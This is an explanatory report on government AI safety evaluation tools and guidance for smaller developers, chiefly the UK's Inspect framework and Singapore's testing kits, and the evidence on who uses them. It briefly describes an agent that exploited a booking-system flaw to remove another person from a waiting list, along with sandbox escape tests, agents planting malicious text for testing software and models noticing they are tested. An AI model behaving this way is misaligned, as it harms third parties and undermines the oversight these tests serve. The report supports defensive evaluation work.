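# Government AI safety tools and guidance for developers outside the leading labs

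## What governments offer, and to which developers

Government AI safety resources are the software, written guidance and test results that public bodies supply to people who build AI systems. They are fairly new. The UK and the US announced the first national institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. The companies that train the most capable models have their own safety staff. Non-frontier developers, meaning companies, labs and public bodies that build or adapt AI without training the most capable models, often have few or none. Public resources could in principle make up for some of this shortage, if these developers use them and act on what they find.

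### The institutes

An AI safety institute is a technical body within government that evaluates advanced AI systems. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a defined scoring method. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a think tank's brief on the UK, US and Japanese bodies, adds that these bodies have a specific mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, points out that institutes can neither compel a company to pause a release nor sanction it. Developers may ignore what they offer. The EU is a partial exception because its equivalent body sets standards that feed into regulation.

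The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is now part of the Cabinet Office. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. HM Treasury promised it another £120 million in October 2026 (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*). According to a ministerial statement to Parliament, its staff concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

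The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has been renamed twice, and its official name since autumn 2026 is CAISSI. Its own NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. It offers developers voluntary agreements. Its staff also examine "adversary" systems for backdoors and foreign influence.

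Singapore's AI Verify Foundation is more commercially oriented. It is a not-for-profit company and, according to its *About the Foundation*, a wholly owned subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy and media. Seven "premier members" set its direction, and IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* lists Google, IBM, Microsoft and IMDA itself among them. Singapore also has a separate AI Safety Institute.

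That institute and its counterparts meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which dates from 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The members run joint tests and completed their first shared guidance in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

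### Four kinds of help

These bodies offer, among other things, software that developers can run themselves. AISI's Inspect, a framework for building and running evaluations, is open source, so anyone can download and modify it. The AI Verify Foundation offers the AI Verify Toolkit and Project Moonshot, a tool for evaluating large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Developers can use these tools without asking permission or reporting the results, but they need someone who can set up the software and interpret the output.

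Written guidance costs even less to distribute, though its intended readers vary. The Network wrote its July document for third-party evaluators, the outside firms and researchers who test other people's models. It covers topics such as choosing benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks for comparing models) and keeping usable logs. France's institute wrote a companion piece that would suit a small company better. It advises evaluators short of time and money to settle first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then to begin with light tests and go deeper only where these find something. The newest American example is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released for public comment on 24 November. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term in CAISI's new name, and uplift is the extra ability a person gains from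 a model's help. Singapore's Starter Kit for testing applications is both guidance and software. It began as voluntary guidelines, which the foundation has since built into Moonshot.

A government can also arrange or pay for the testing. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a supervised programme, pairs companies that deploy AI with specialist testing firms, so companies without their own testers can use outside ones. In the US, NIST announced an AI Technology Evaluation in July. It will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. AISI also tests models, but its best-known testing is mostly for the leading companies, whose models it examines before release.

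Finally, governments publish test results for models whose developers did not request testing. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported on the hacking abilities of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and change them. CAISI (2026) published its own 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2. These reports require no work from the developer and may be most useful to its customers.

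### Four kinds of developer

An application developer builds a product, such as a bank's customer assistant or a tool that summarises medical notes, on a model that someone else trained. It usually has no say over the model, but it controls the instructions, the documents the model can consult, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the other software the model can operate. Test results for the model alone are of limited use because the product may fail in ways the model would not. Singapore's institute focused its contribution to the Network's work on how to test systems as opposed to models. A starter kit or an arranged test of the finished product suits these developers best. Published government results are useful mainly for choosing which model to build on.

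Firms that fine-tune open models continue training them on their own data. In an open-weight model, the main remaining safeguard against harmful use is usually its training to refuse certain requests. AISI notes that anyone with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. A firm that alters the weights, even for innocent reasons, therefore cannot assume that test results for the original model still hold. It has to test again after each substantial change, and software it can run itself suits this far better than a one-off trial.

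Smaller labs that train their own models cannot inherit safety work from an upstream company. They could use all four kinds of help, but guidance may matter most, because they have to decide for themselves which dangers to look for, and their choices differ from those of the leading labs. The safety policy of Cohere, a Canadian lab that sells mainly to businesses, focuses on malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code, while Anthropic's concentrates on weapons, cyber operations and AI that speeds up AI research. Institutes whose tests follow national-security priorities will help more with the dangers on Anthropic's list than with those on Cohere's.

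Large foreign labs some months behind the leaders, such as Z.ai, are a different case. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026. It judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. A company in that position can afford safety staff. Free software and guidance may still save it some effort, and it can use them without any formal contact with the governments that publish them. A testing agreement with CAISI looks much less likely, because CAISI also has to search "adversary" models for hidden malicious behaviour. Such a lab will still get published test results from Western governments, whether it wants them or not.

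### What a safety team does

A developer's in-house safety team has eight tasks: identifying threats, choosing tests, running them in ways that draw out the model's full capabilities, interpreting the results, building safeguards, advising on release, monitoring use and responding to incidents. The fullest public evidence on how companies divide this work comes from their safety policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

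The team begins by working out how the model could plausibly cause harm. METR found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common concerns. The team then picks or builds tests for those threats and runs them. Running them well requires elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and enough computing power. A model that fails a carelessly run test looks safer than it is. Only seven of the twelve policies commit to full elicitation, and government testers also limit it. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did no elicitation specific to them.

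Developers then have to interpret the scores, which is difficult. In one of AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got partway through a long attack and stalled. AISI could not tell from the record alone whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had failed to sustain a long plan. The two explanations imply different risks. Someone on the developer's team has to judge between them, because the safeguards and the advice on whether to release depend on that judgment. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for safeguards at deployment, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment.

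Safety work continues after a model is released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists the company's measures by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while its own staff use a model, protection against misuse once the public has it, and then incident response. Developers of open-weight models cannot take all of these measures, because they cannot monitor how a model is used on other people's computers or recall a copy.

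### Uptake and effect

Uptake is whether a developer uses a resource, and effect is whether its models or decisions become safer as a result. Governments and their partners mostly have figures related to uptake, and the usual ones measure even that poorly.

Download counts are an unreliable measure of how widely Inspect is used. Programmers install it from PyPI, a public repository of Python software whose download logs anyone can query. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls the resulting counts "highly inaccurate". Copies stored on a user's machine lower the count, scripts that fetch a package repeatedly raise it, and private mirrors can do either. PyPI Stats, a site that displays the figures, suggests that mirrors probably hide real use of popular packages and inflate the numbers for less common ones. A government's evaluation tool is a specialist product,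 so its count may well be too high. Even an accurate count would not distinguish a small firm from a student, or from a leading lab that needed no help.

Membership lists are also weak evidence of who uses the tools. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reported that when NIST invited new members to its AI consortium in May 2026, it asked for organisations with relevant technical capabilities. Such members join to contribute expertise and may never use what the consortium produces. The AI Verify Foundation's newer members include a casino resort, Resorts World Sentosa, and a software firm, SmartOSC, whose statement of support is largely about its own AI product. Another member, ABV, writes in the foundation's *What our general members say* that joining reinforces its role as a "safety layer" for businesses. These firms may use the foundation's tools heavily, but their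 statements are not evidence of whether they do.

Companies do not always fulfil even specific public promises. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing governance practices but published no framework for severe risks.

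A named developer reporting results from a particular tool, or a case study detailed enough to check, would be better evidence of uptake, but would not by itself show that the tool had an effect. A company can run a test, file the report and ship the product unchanged, or fix a fault that its own engineers would soon have caught. Careful companies are also more likely to adopt safety tools, so a finding that a tool's users have safer products would not show that the tool made them safer. Showing an effect requires a decision or a model that changed, and some reason to think it would not have changed without the tool.

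### Why a government might provide this, and why it might not work

The economic case for public provision is strong because good tests are expensive to build but cheap to reuse. One of AISI's simulated corporate networks, The Last Ones, contains about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Specialists had to design all of it, but a full-length run then cost only about $85 in model fees for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. No small firm would build such a network for its own use, and it would be wasteful for fifty firms to each build one. Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. CAISI works with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, which is useful for judging whether a model's alarming answer about a chemical weapon is actually dangerous.

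The saving is smaller than those prices suggest, because a firm that copies a test still needs expert judgement to use it. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that, after their pilot of application testing, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

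The developers who most need help may also have the least reason to accept it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* puts the leading open models only months behind the best closed ones in ability but far behind in safety. Their makers compete on capability and price, and careful testing can only slow them down or bring bad news. Legal duties often fall on other companies. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires "large frontier developers" to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and those companies are the likeliest to have safety teams already. Application developers have more reason to accept help. If a bank's assistant gives customers wrong answers, the bank hears about it and may have to pay. But if someone strips the refusals from an open model and uses it to break into a hospital's network, the hospital bears the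 loss, and the lab that released the model may never learn that its model was used.

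## The UK's Inspect framework: how it works and who uses it

AISI released Inspect, its evaluation framework, in May 2024. It now develops the software with Meridian Labs, a non-profit that makes evaluation tools, according to UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation. A user writes a test in Python and runs it with one command. The test can run on models from more than 20 providers or on an open-weight model on the user's own hardware. A small firm can therefore run the same test on a paid model and a downloaded one before deciding which to build on.

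### How a test works

A test in Inspect, called a task, combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table of samples, usually with a column of prompts and a column of ideal answers or grading notes. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. The scorer grades that answer by matching text, having a model judge it, or applying a rule the user has written.

UK AISI's *Tutorial* includes a small test of security advice. One sample question is how to store passwords for a login database, and the target answer is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt. Before the question, the solver adds an instruction to reply in a few words, as a security expert would. A correct reply could take many forms, so the scorer uses a language model to check whether the reply agrees with the target. The test takes about twenty lines of code.

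In those twenty lines, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names a different grader. This may do little harm in a quiz about passwords, but it could ruin a test of whether a model helps with dangerous requests, because a model that misses the danger in a request may also miss it in its own reply. Naming another grader takes one extra option in the command, but beginners may not know that it matters.

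A solver can also be an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a problem in many steps. In the tutorial's hacking exercise, the model must find a string of text hidden on a Linux machine. It gets a command line and Python, and it repeatedly reasons, acts and looks at the result until it submits an answer. The example allows three attempts and at most 30 messages. Users can also cap the time, the money spent and the number of tokens, the fragments of text that providers usually charge for. These limits affect the score, so a result means little unless the tester also reports the limits.

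Inspect can also test an application developer's finished product, though this takes some programming. The developer can write a custom solver or use an existing coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, instead. An older version of the *Inspect* home page describes a bridge to agents built with third-party frameworks such as LangChain.

Inspect writes a log of every run. Users can open it in a browser to read what the model received, what it replied and how the scorer marked the reply, or load the results into a table for statistics. Testers can check the logs to see whether a model failed only because a tool was broken, or passed only because it found the answer in a file.

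Agents can produce logs too long for anyone to read in full. Inspect Scout, described on Meridian Labs' package page, *Transcript Analysis for AI Agents*, uses a language model to search them. The user writes a question, such as whether the assistant refused the request, and the model answers it for each transcript. AISI suggests using these scans to find refusals, badly configured environments and signs that a model realised it was being tested. The scanning model makes mistakes, so someone still has to check a sample of its answers by hand.

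### Sandboxes for agents

A model that can run commands can also do damage during a test. Inspect therefore uses sandboxes, isolated computing environments in which a model's actions cannot reach real systems. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect and the model both run outside the sandbox. When the model issues a command to run code, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and returns the output, so Inspect starts everything that happens there.

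The toolkit offers three ways to build the sandbox. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with and uses containers, which are separate compartments that share one operating system. A plugin for Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers, suits more complex simulations and starts or stops containers as demand changes. A plugin for Proxmox uses virtual machines, which imitate whole computers and are harder to break out of than containers. AISI recommends virtual machines for high-risk tests.

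An accompanying protocol helps users decide separately how far to restrict the model's tools, how strongly to protect the host machine, and how much of the network to leave open. A travel chatbot that only produces text needs hardly any isolation. A coding assistant should probably run in a container with no internet access, and a test of whether a model can escape its sandbox calls for a virtual machine. A senior responsible owner is meant to make these decisions with a technical lead, though in a very small firm one person may fill both roles.

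AISI says its main concern at present is agents damaging infrastructure by accident. It is also preparing for agents that attack the testing software, for example by planting malicious text in the output that Inspect reads back. Most product engineers have not had to think about either problem, so the protocol may be as useful to them as the code.

### The ready-made tests

Most users will want to start from existing tests. Inspect Evals, a companion library, holds tests that other people have written or adapted. AISI launched it in November 2024 with Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that runs AI safety projects. The library had more than 90 tests by September 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026. AISI's current catalogue, *Evals*, also lists tests from Inspect Harbor, a Meridian package.

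Many of these tests measure general ability in coding, reasoning or factual knowledge. A smaller number, in the safeguards section of UK AISI's *Inspect Evals*, directly address application developers' concerns. One attacks agents with prompts meant to make them leak data, misuse their tools or bypass content rules. Another checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressed to lie. Because the questions are public, they may be in models' training data.

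A decent laptop is enough for nearly everything except hosting a large model. The release notes for UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) recommend 100 gigabytes of free disk space for comfort. Most tests need only half a gigabyte of memory, though some that use containers need up to 32 gigabytes.

The quality of the tests is a bigger problem. Arcadia Impact, which then maintained the library under contract to AISI, collected complaints from users for a funding appeal in autumn 2025. Some tests crashed. Others failed silently because a tool was set up wrongly or a model cheated in a way the scorer did not detect. A new version of a Hugging Face library stopped some tests from running, and similar changes could also shift results without anyone noticing. Users were checking the tests themselves before trusting them, which duplicated effort.

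The detailed complaints in that survey came from six people at AISI and two at CAISI, who test models professionally and can recognise an odd score. A product engineer running a benchmark for the first time would probably accept the score without question. The maintainers have since begun accepting code only from contributors they have approved in advance, and they ask anyone who finds a fault to upload the log as evidence.

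### The Engineering Playbook

The AI Security Institute published its Engineering Playbook on 18 June 2026 to cover what Inspect does not. As the institute explains in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, a serious testing operation needs somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to track calls to model providers, and computers big enough to host models. Teams rarely document this work, and new teams tend to start from scratch.

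The Playbook divides the work into five layers. Evaluate, the layer Inspect handles, covers writing tests that other people can repeat and that allow fair comparison between providers. Isolate covers the sandboxes. Connect is a gateway between an organisation's researchers and model providers, which lets the organisation audit calls and control spending. Run gives researchers a working platform, including a machine, data and a way to deploy finished applications. Scale covers hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

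An application developer needs Evaluate, and also Isolate if its product can take actions. The cost controls in Connect would help anyone who pays by the token. Run and Scale suit organisations with research staff and large computing budgets. AISI says a single researcher can use one component without the others, but it also suggests that others use all five as a pattern for "building their own AISI". A new institute in another country may want to do this, but it would have to rebuild part of the stack from the description because only some of the code is open.

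### A worked example

Suppose a small firm sells a chatbot to pharmacies. It writes a dataset of 200 requests that the chatbot should refuse, such as asking how to get prescription drugs without a prescription. The solver sends each request to the model along with the firm's instructions. The scorer, a model from another company, checks whether the chatbot complied, which it did for 12 of the 200 requests.

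The compliance rate is 12/200, or 6%. A different set of 200 similar requests would have given a somewhat different rate, and the standard error measures how much such rates typically vary. For a proportion *p* among *n* independent requests, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.06 × 0.94/200), or about 1.7 percentage points. Inspect can print the standard error beside the score. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the rate, from roughly 3% to 9%.

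The firm now knows that its chatbot does not reliably refuse requests like these, and that the true failure rate is probably between one in a hundred and one in five. It also has twelve transcripts, which may be more useful than the percentage. If nine of them involve the same drug, or the same claim to be a nurse, the engineers can work on that first.

The interval covers only chance variation among similar requests. It doesn't show how the model would respond to requests in Polish if all 200 were in English, or to attackers more inventive than the firm's staff. Persistence also raises a user's chance of success. If each reply had an independent 6% chance of compliance, a user who asked ten times would succeed at least once about 46% of the time (1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46). With real models, some requests always fail and others often work, so the firm would have to repeat its requests to find out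 how often persistence works.

Grading errors could badly distort the figure. If the grading model mistakes 3% of refusals for compliance, about six of the twelve failures are false alarms. It may also have missed real failures. The count also gives a harmless slip the same weight as a dangerous instruction. A chatbot that refused everything, including questions about cough syrup, would get a perfect score, so the firm needs a second dataset of ordinary questions that the chatbot should answer.

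Suppose the firm rewrites its instructions and tests again, and the chatbot complies with only 6 requests, halving the rate. If the second test used 200 new requests, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about −1 to 7 percentage points, which includes no improvement. Reusing the old requests allows a sharper comparison. If six former failures became refusals and nothing got worse, a useless change would produce a result this one-sided only about 1 time in 32. But the firm wrote its new instructions after reading those failures, so they may only help with the requests in that test. It should keep some requests back for the second round.

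Even if a chatbot fails none of 200 test requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a chatbot that receives a thousand such requests a month would fail about fifteen times. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the failures are, and Inspect has no setting for making that judgment.

### The professional evaluators

The best evidence that people use Inspect comes from organisations that gave up their own software for it. Apollo Research, which tests leading models for deception, had already built its own framework and run tens of thousands of samples with it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, written when AISI was still called the Safety Institute, explains why Apollo switched. Apollo's engineers worried about weeks of migration work and losing control over design, and they missed some of their own framework's type safety (automatic checks that catch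 mismatched data before a program runs).

After a three-month trial, Apollo switched to Inspect anyway and decided to write all new tests in it. It wanted to stop duplicating work and translating tests for partners who used other frameworks. The Inspect team's fast support was also a major reason. The team often answered complicated questions within minutes or hours, and many features Apollo requested were available the next morning.

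AISI's announcement of the Playbook attributes Apollo's choice of Inspect to "features which would take us months to build ourselves". In its own post, Apollo used those words to describe features it expected Inspect's developers to add. Apollo was relying on those developers, and expected them to maintain the software for "at least a few years". Few small firms will get that kind of overnight service, because no team could provide it to thousands of users.

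METR is winding down work on new features for Vivaria, its own web-based testing tool, and advises new projects to use Inspect. It has also published Hawk, which runs Inspect tests in the cloud. AISI says that other governments have also adopted Inspect and that AISI helped CAISI, METR and Apollo set up the sandboxing tools. CAISI has since used Inspect to test Chinese models.

Some leading labs also appear to use Inspect. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, lists Anthropic, DeepMind and Grok, xAI's model, among the adopters. His source may have been Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, who had just given a guest lecture in Husain's course. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of large developers' testing, reports that one of them ran two public cybersecurity benchmarks in Inspect.

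This is strong evidence of uptake, because Apollo and METR could judge the software properly and switching to it took effort. But Apollo, METR and the labs would all have tested models without Inspect. It saved them time and gave them a common format.

### The search for smaller users

The UK government hoped Inspect would be used more widely. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists start-ups among its intended users. The catalogue also invites people to describe how they have used each tool, and nobody has done so for Inspect. This is weak evidence about how widely it is used, since busy engineers seldom submit such descriptions. In *Case Study*, Allaire (2024), who then worked at AISI, wrote of collaboration among a narrower group of researchers, safety organisations, governments and "frontier model providers". The known users closely match his list.

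Download figures for Inspect and Inspect Evals are large, but automated downloads probably make up most of them. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* lists 115.5 million Inspect downloads in total and about 3.7 million in the latest 30 days, compared with the 1.9 million a month that Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* listed in August 2025. Inspect Evals adds about 456,000 a month, according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai*. The most downloaded version of Inspect in the latest quarter dated from before late May 2026. The ordinary install command gets the newest version, so downloads of old versions usually come from scripts.

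Inspect has far fewer stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like, than downloads. It had 2,170 stars in June 2026, according to Good First Issue, or one for roughly every 1,700 monthly downloads. A few organisations running tests on hundreds of rented machines could produce that ratio, so the download figures are consistent with thousands of small firms using Inspect or almost none.

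Contributor counts are harder to inflate. The AI Security Institute said at the launch of Inspect Evals in November 2024 that Inspect itself had over 50 contributors, and by June 2026 the number was above 240. These counts don't measure how many people use Inspect, however, and most contributors do little. By August 2025, GitHub accounts had proposed 1,613 changes to the code, and 1,000 came from three accounts, two of them Allaire's.

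Arcadia Impact's funding appeal gives some more direct evidence of who the users are. Arcadia asked users of Inspect Evals for supporting statements and printed all eight it received. Five came from AISI staff and three from people who had contributed code, including a software engineer at the data company Cloudera and a Harvard student interning at Amazon's cloud business. They praised the maintainers and the documentation, and the Cloudera engineer had no trouble getting the tool to run. None of them described testing an employer's product.

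No small or non-Western lab seems to have published a model card, the document in which a lab describes a model and its test results, that reports safety tests run in Inspect. Nor is there a documented case of a start-up changing a product because of such a test. Husain's course introduced Inspect to people who build applications, and some of them may well use it. Companies have little reason to announce which software they test with, so small developers may use Inspect without saying so, but nobody, including AISI, can currently show that they do.

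The lack of evidence that smaller developers use Inspect is more significant because such evidence exists for a rival tool, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. This free framework dates from 2020 and is published by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. According to EleutherAI's *A framework for evaluating language models*, dozens of organisations have used it internally, including Cohere, Nous Research and Mosaic ML, smaller developers that train or adapt their own models. Hundreds of papers have also used it.

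The figures also support this, with some allowance for the harness's head start. Ecosyste.ms recorded 9,961 stars for the harness in September 2025, when Inspect had about 1,300. A 2024 snapshot in Ecosyste.ms' *Packages* lists 252 repositories that depended on the harness. The same service lists none for Inspect, which must be wrong, since Inspect Evals depends on it. At the time of the snapshot, the harness had only about 55 monthly downloads per star, a ratio that looks much more like people installing software to try it.

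Developers outside the West also contribute to the harness. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval* lists two contributed tests in Egyptian Arabic, EgyMMLU and EgyHellaSwag, which are adapted from well-known English tests, and a grammar test covering many languages. A lab that serves Arabic speakers could use these tests.

Much of the harness's popularity probably has little to do with safety. It ran the tests for Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, so labs that wanted to rank well had good reason to run the same tests themselves first. It mostly measures capability, which attracts customers. Inspect is better suited to testing agents and dangerous skills, where a small lab has less to gain from publishing a score. If this is right, small labs are able to adopt a free testing tool, and better documentation for Inspect would not lead many more of them to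 use it. More might use it if customers or a public ranking required safety results.

### If the UK government stopped maintaining it

AISI released Inspect under the MIT licence, which, as It's FOSS explained at the time, lets anyone copy, modify, merge, publish and distribute the code. The main condition is to keep the copyright and licence notice. A company may build Inspect into a commercial product and keep its own additions secret. The licence has no expiry date, so if the government cut AISI's budget or closed it, anyone with a copy could carry on using Inspect and start a new public version.

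Inspect's licence disclaims all warranties and does not oblige anyone to fix the software. Testing software needs frequent updates because providers change how programs connect to their models, and the outside libraries it relies on also change, as the Hugging Face trouble showed. If Inspect were abandoned, a firm's copy would probably run its existing tests for some months and then begin to fail on new models. A small firm would have the legal right to repair its copy but may not have a programmer who could do it.

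Much of the upkeep has already moved outside government. Allaire now works at Meridian Labs, which he founded, and PyPI's *JJ Allaire* page lists fifteen Python packages under his account, including Inspect, Inspect Evals and Scout. According to UK AISI's list of extensions, the institute maintains the sandboxes for Kubernetes, Proxmox and Amazon's virtual machines. Meridian maintains Scout, as well as a charting tool and a commercial cloud sandbox, and other groups and individuals maintain the rest. Anthropic has also handed Meridian the development of Petri, its open-source tool for testing models for deception and similar behaviour, to keep the tool independent of any AI lab.

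The code is still in a GitHub account named after the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government abolished in 2023. If AISI withdrew, it could transfer the project to Meridian, or Meridian could copy it and continue at another address, and users would have to change a link. The project would suffer more from losing Meridian, and Allaire in particular, than from losing the government's name.

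In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff for Inspect Evals. AISI had been funding 1.5 but was short of money and cut this to 1.2. Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering a week to answer users promptly and expected to have fewer than 45, so it appealed for $50,000 on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. Individual grant-makers supplied the money. One of them, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, gave $10,000 and said a large funder should be paying hundreds of thousands or millions.

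By September 2026 another London non-profit, Generality Labs, was maintaining the library. Some of the work on Inspect's other packages has had even less support. One programmer raised money, again through Manifund, for a month of full-time contributions. He reports that Meridian based two of its packages on his code, and asks for another $10,000 to cover the next month.

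## Singapore's testing toolkit and assurance programme for application developers

Singapore's government deals directly with application developers, the group hardest to find among Inspect's users. IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, publish a governance checklist, free testing software and testing guides. They also introduce companies to outside testers, and in October 2026 the foundation accredited the first five testing firms. Almost all of this work concerns finished applications rather than the models inside them.

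### Why Singapore tests applications

A language model can pass all its maker's safety tests and still end up in an unsafe product. Suppose a hospital connects such a model to its guidelines on drug doses. A doctor asks about a child's dose, but the search software fetches the page for adults. The model then summarises the wrong page accurately, a fault that testing the model alone would not reveal.

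The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) attributes the difference to context and complexity. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk can, so a model may be good enough for the helpdesk but not for the hospital. An application also connects the model to company data, older software and business procedures, any of which can fail. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that a model with excellent leaderboard scores may fail in an application that involves specialised data, filters or long conversations.

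Agents widen the gap. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports an example that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave in October. Someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent exploited a weakness in the booking system to remove another person from the waiting list. The failure depended on both the model's behaviour and the weakness in the booking system.

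### AI Verify, Moonshot and the Starter Kit

IMDA released the AI Verify Testing Framework, the oldest of Singapore's tools, in 2022 for traditional AI, such as systems that score loan applications. It is a checklist of processes under 11 governance principles, including transparency, explainability, safety, fairness and human oversight. Each principle has outcomes for the company to meet, such as testing regularly for safety and possible harms, or testing for bias. The checklist gives engineers little guidance on how to run these tests.

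IMDA extended the framework to generative AI in 2025. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Singapore has published two crosswalks, which match AI Verify's items to those in NIST's voluntary risk framework and its supplement on generative AI. A company that has completed AI Verify can reuse much of the work when an American customer asks about NIST's framework. The link to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is looser. IMDA describes its testing guide as aligned with one group of the standard's controls. That alignment may save paperwork, but a company that wants an ISO certificate still needs a separate audit.

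Project Moonshot, the software that runs tests, has a web interface, whereas Inspect's users write Python. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes how the user selects an application or a model, enters an access key and picks a risk to test. Moonshot then runs a benchmark and scores the replies against reference answers or grading criteria. IMDA lets each company set its own pass mark, since a tool for medical diagnosis needs a higher one than a tool for general enquiries.

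IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) explains which tests to choose. A 2025 draft covered four risks. IMDA then took comments from more than 60 companies and published version 1.0 in January 2026 with a fifth risk, bias in decisions. Developers first test the whole application as a user would see it. If the results are poor, they test its parts to find the cause.

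| Risk | Tests of the whole application | Parts to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Questions within its subject and outside it | Document retrieval |
| Bias in decisions | Comparing results across groups; changing one personal detail at a time | The model and other components |
| Undesirable content | How often it appears, how easily users can provoke it, and whether the application refuses too much | Input and output filters |
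| Data leakage | Which sensitive data escapes, how easily, and whether the application refuses too much | Standing instructions to the model |
| Adversarial prompts | Attacks that users type in; attacks hidden in material the application reads | Input filters |

The two bias tests can give different results, so a firm may need both. For a recruitment tool, the first test compares the shares of male and female applicants it recommends. The second changes the sex on a single CV and checks whether the recommendation changes. A gap in the first test may reflect differences between the men and women who applied. The second can miss bias in a tool that marks down career breaks, which women take more often.

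Few of these tests come ready to run. IMDA listed ten recommended benchmarks in January 2026, but only two were in Moonshot, one for harmful content by Western standards and one for prompt attacks. IMDA was still developing five more, on facts, law and offensive content in Singapore and Southeast Asia. It recommended none for bias or data leakage because those tests depend too much on what the application does and what data it holds, so firms concerned about either have to write their own.

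A second Starter Kit, for agents, followed on 14 October 2026, after IMDA consulted more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit's four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then monitor and retest. Developers check whether the agent finished the task, which tools it used, what data it opened and whether it kept within its permissions, because an agent that booked a gym class by removing another person from it would still pass a test of the outcome alone.

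### The 2025 pilot

The foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how such testing works on real products. They paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be in use or close to it, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation. Most of the work took place between March and May.

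The 17 applications came from ten industries, including banking, insurance, healthcare and technology. They included an airport's chatbot, a tool for screening job candidates, an assistant for money-laundering investigators and a service that checks suspicious messages for scams. Twelve were for employees and five for customers or the public. In 12 of the 17, a person reviewed or acted on the output. Most of the applications summarised documents or used them to answer questions, and only three used a model to direct an agent.

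Deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, followed by breaches of industry rules and unsafe content. Deciding how to test for these took much of the time. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part". Even a standard metric could mislead, because a "faithfulness" score may measure whether the source document supports each claim in a summary, or only whether the source contradicts it. Only the first version detects an invented detail that the source never mentions.

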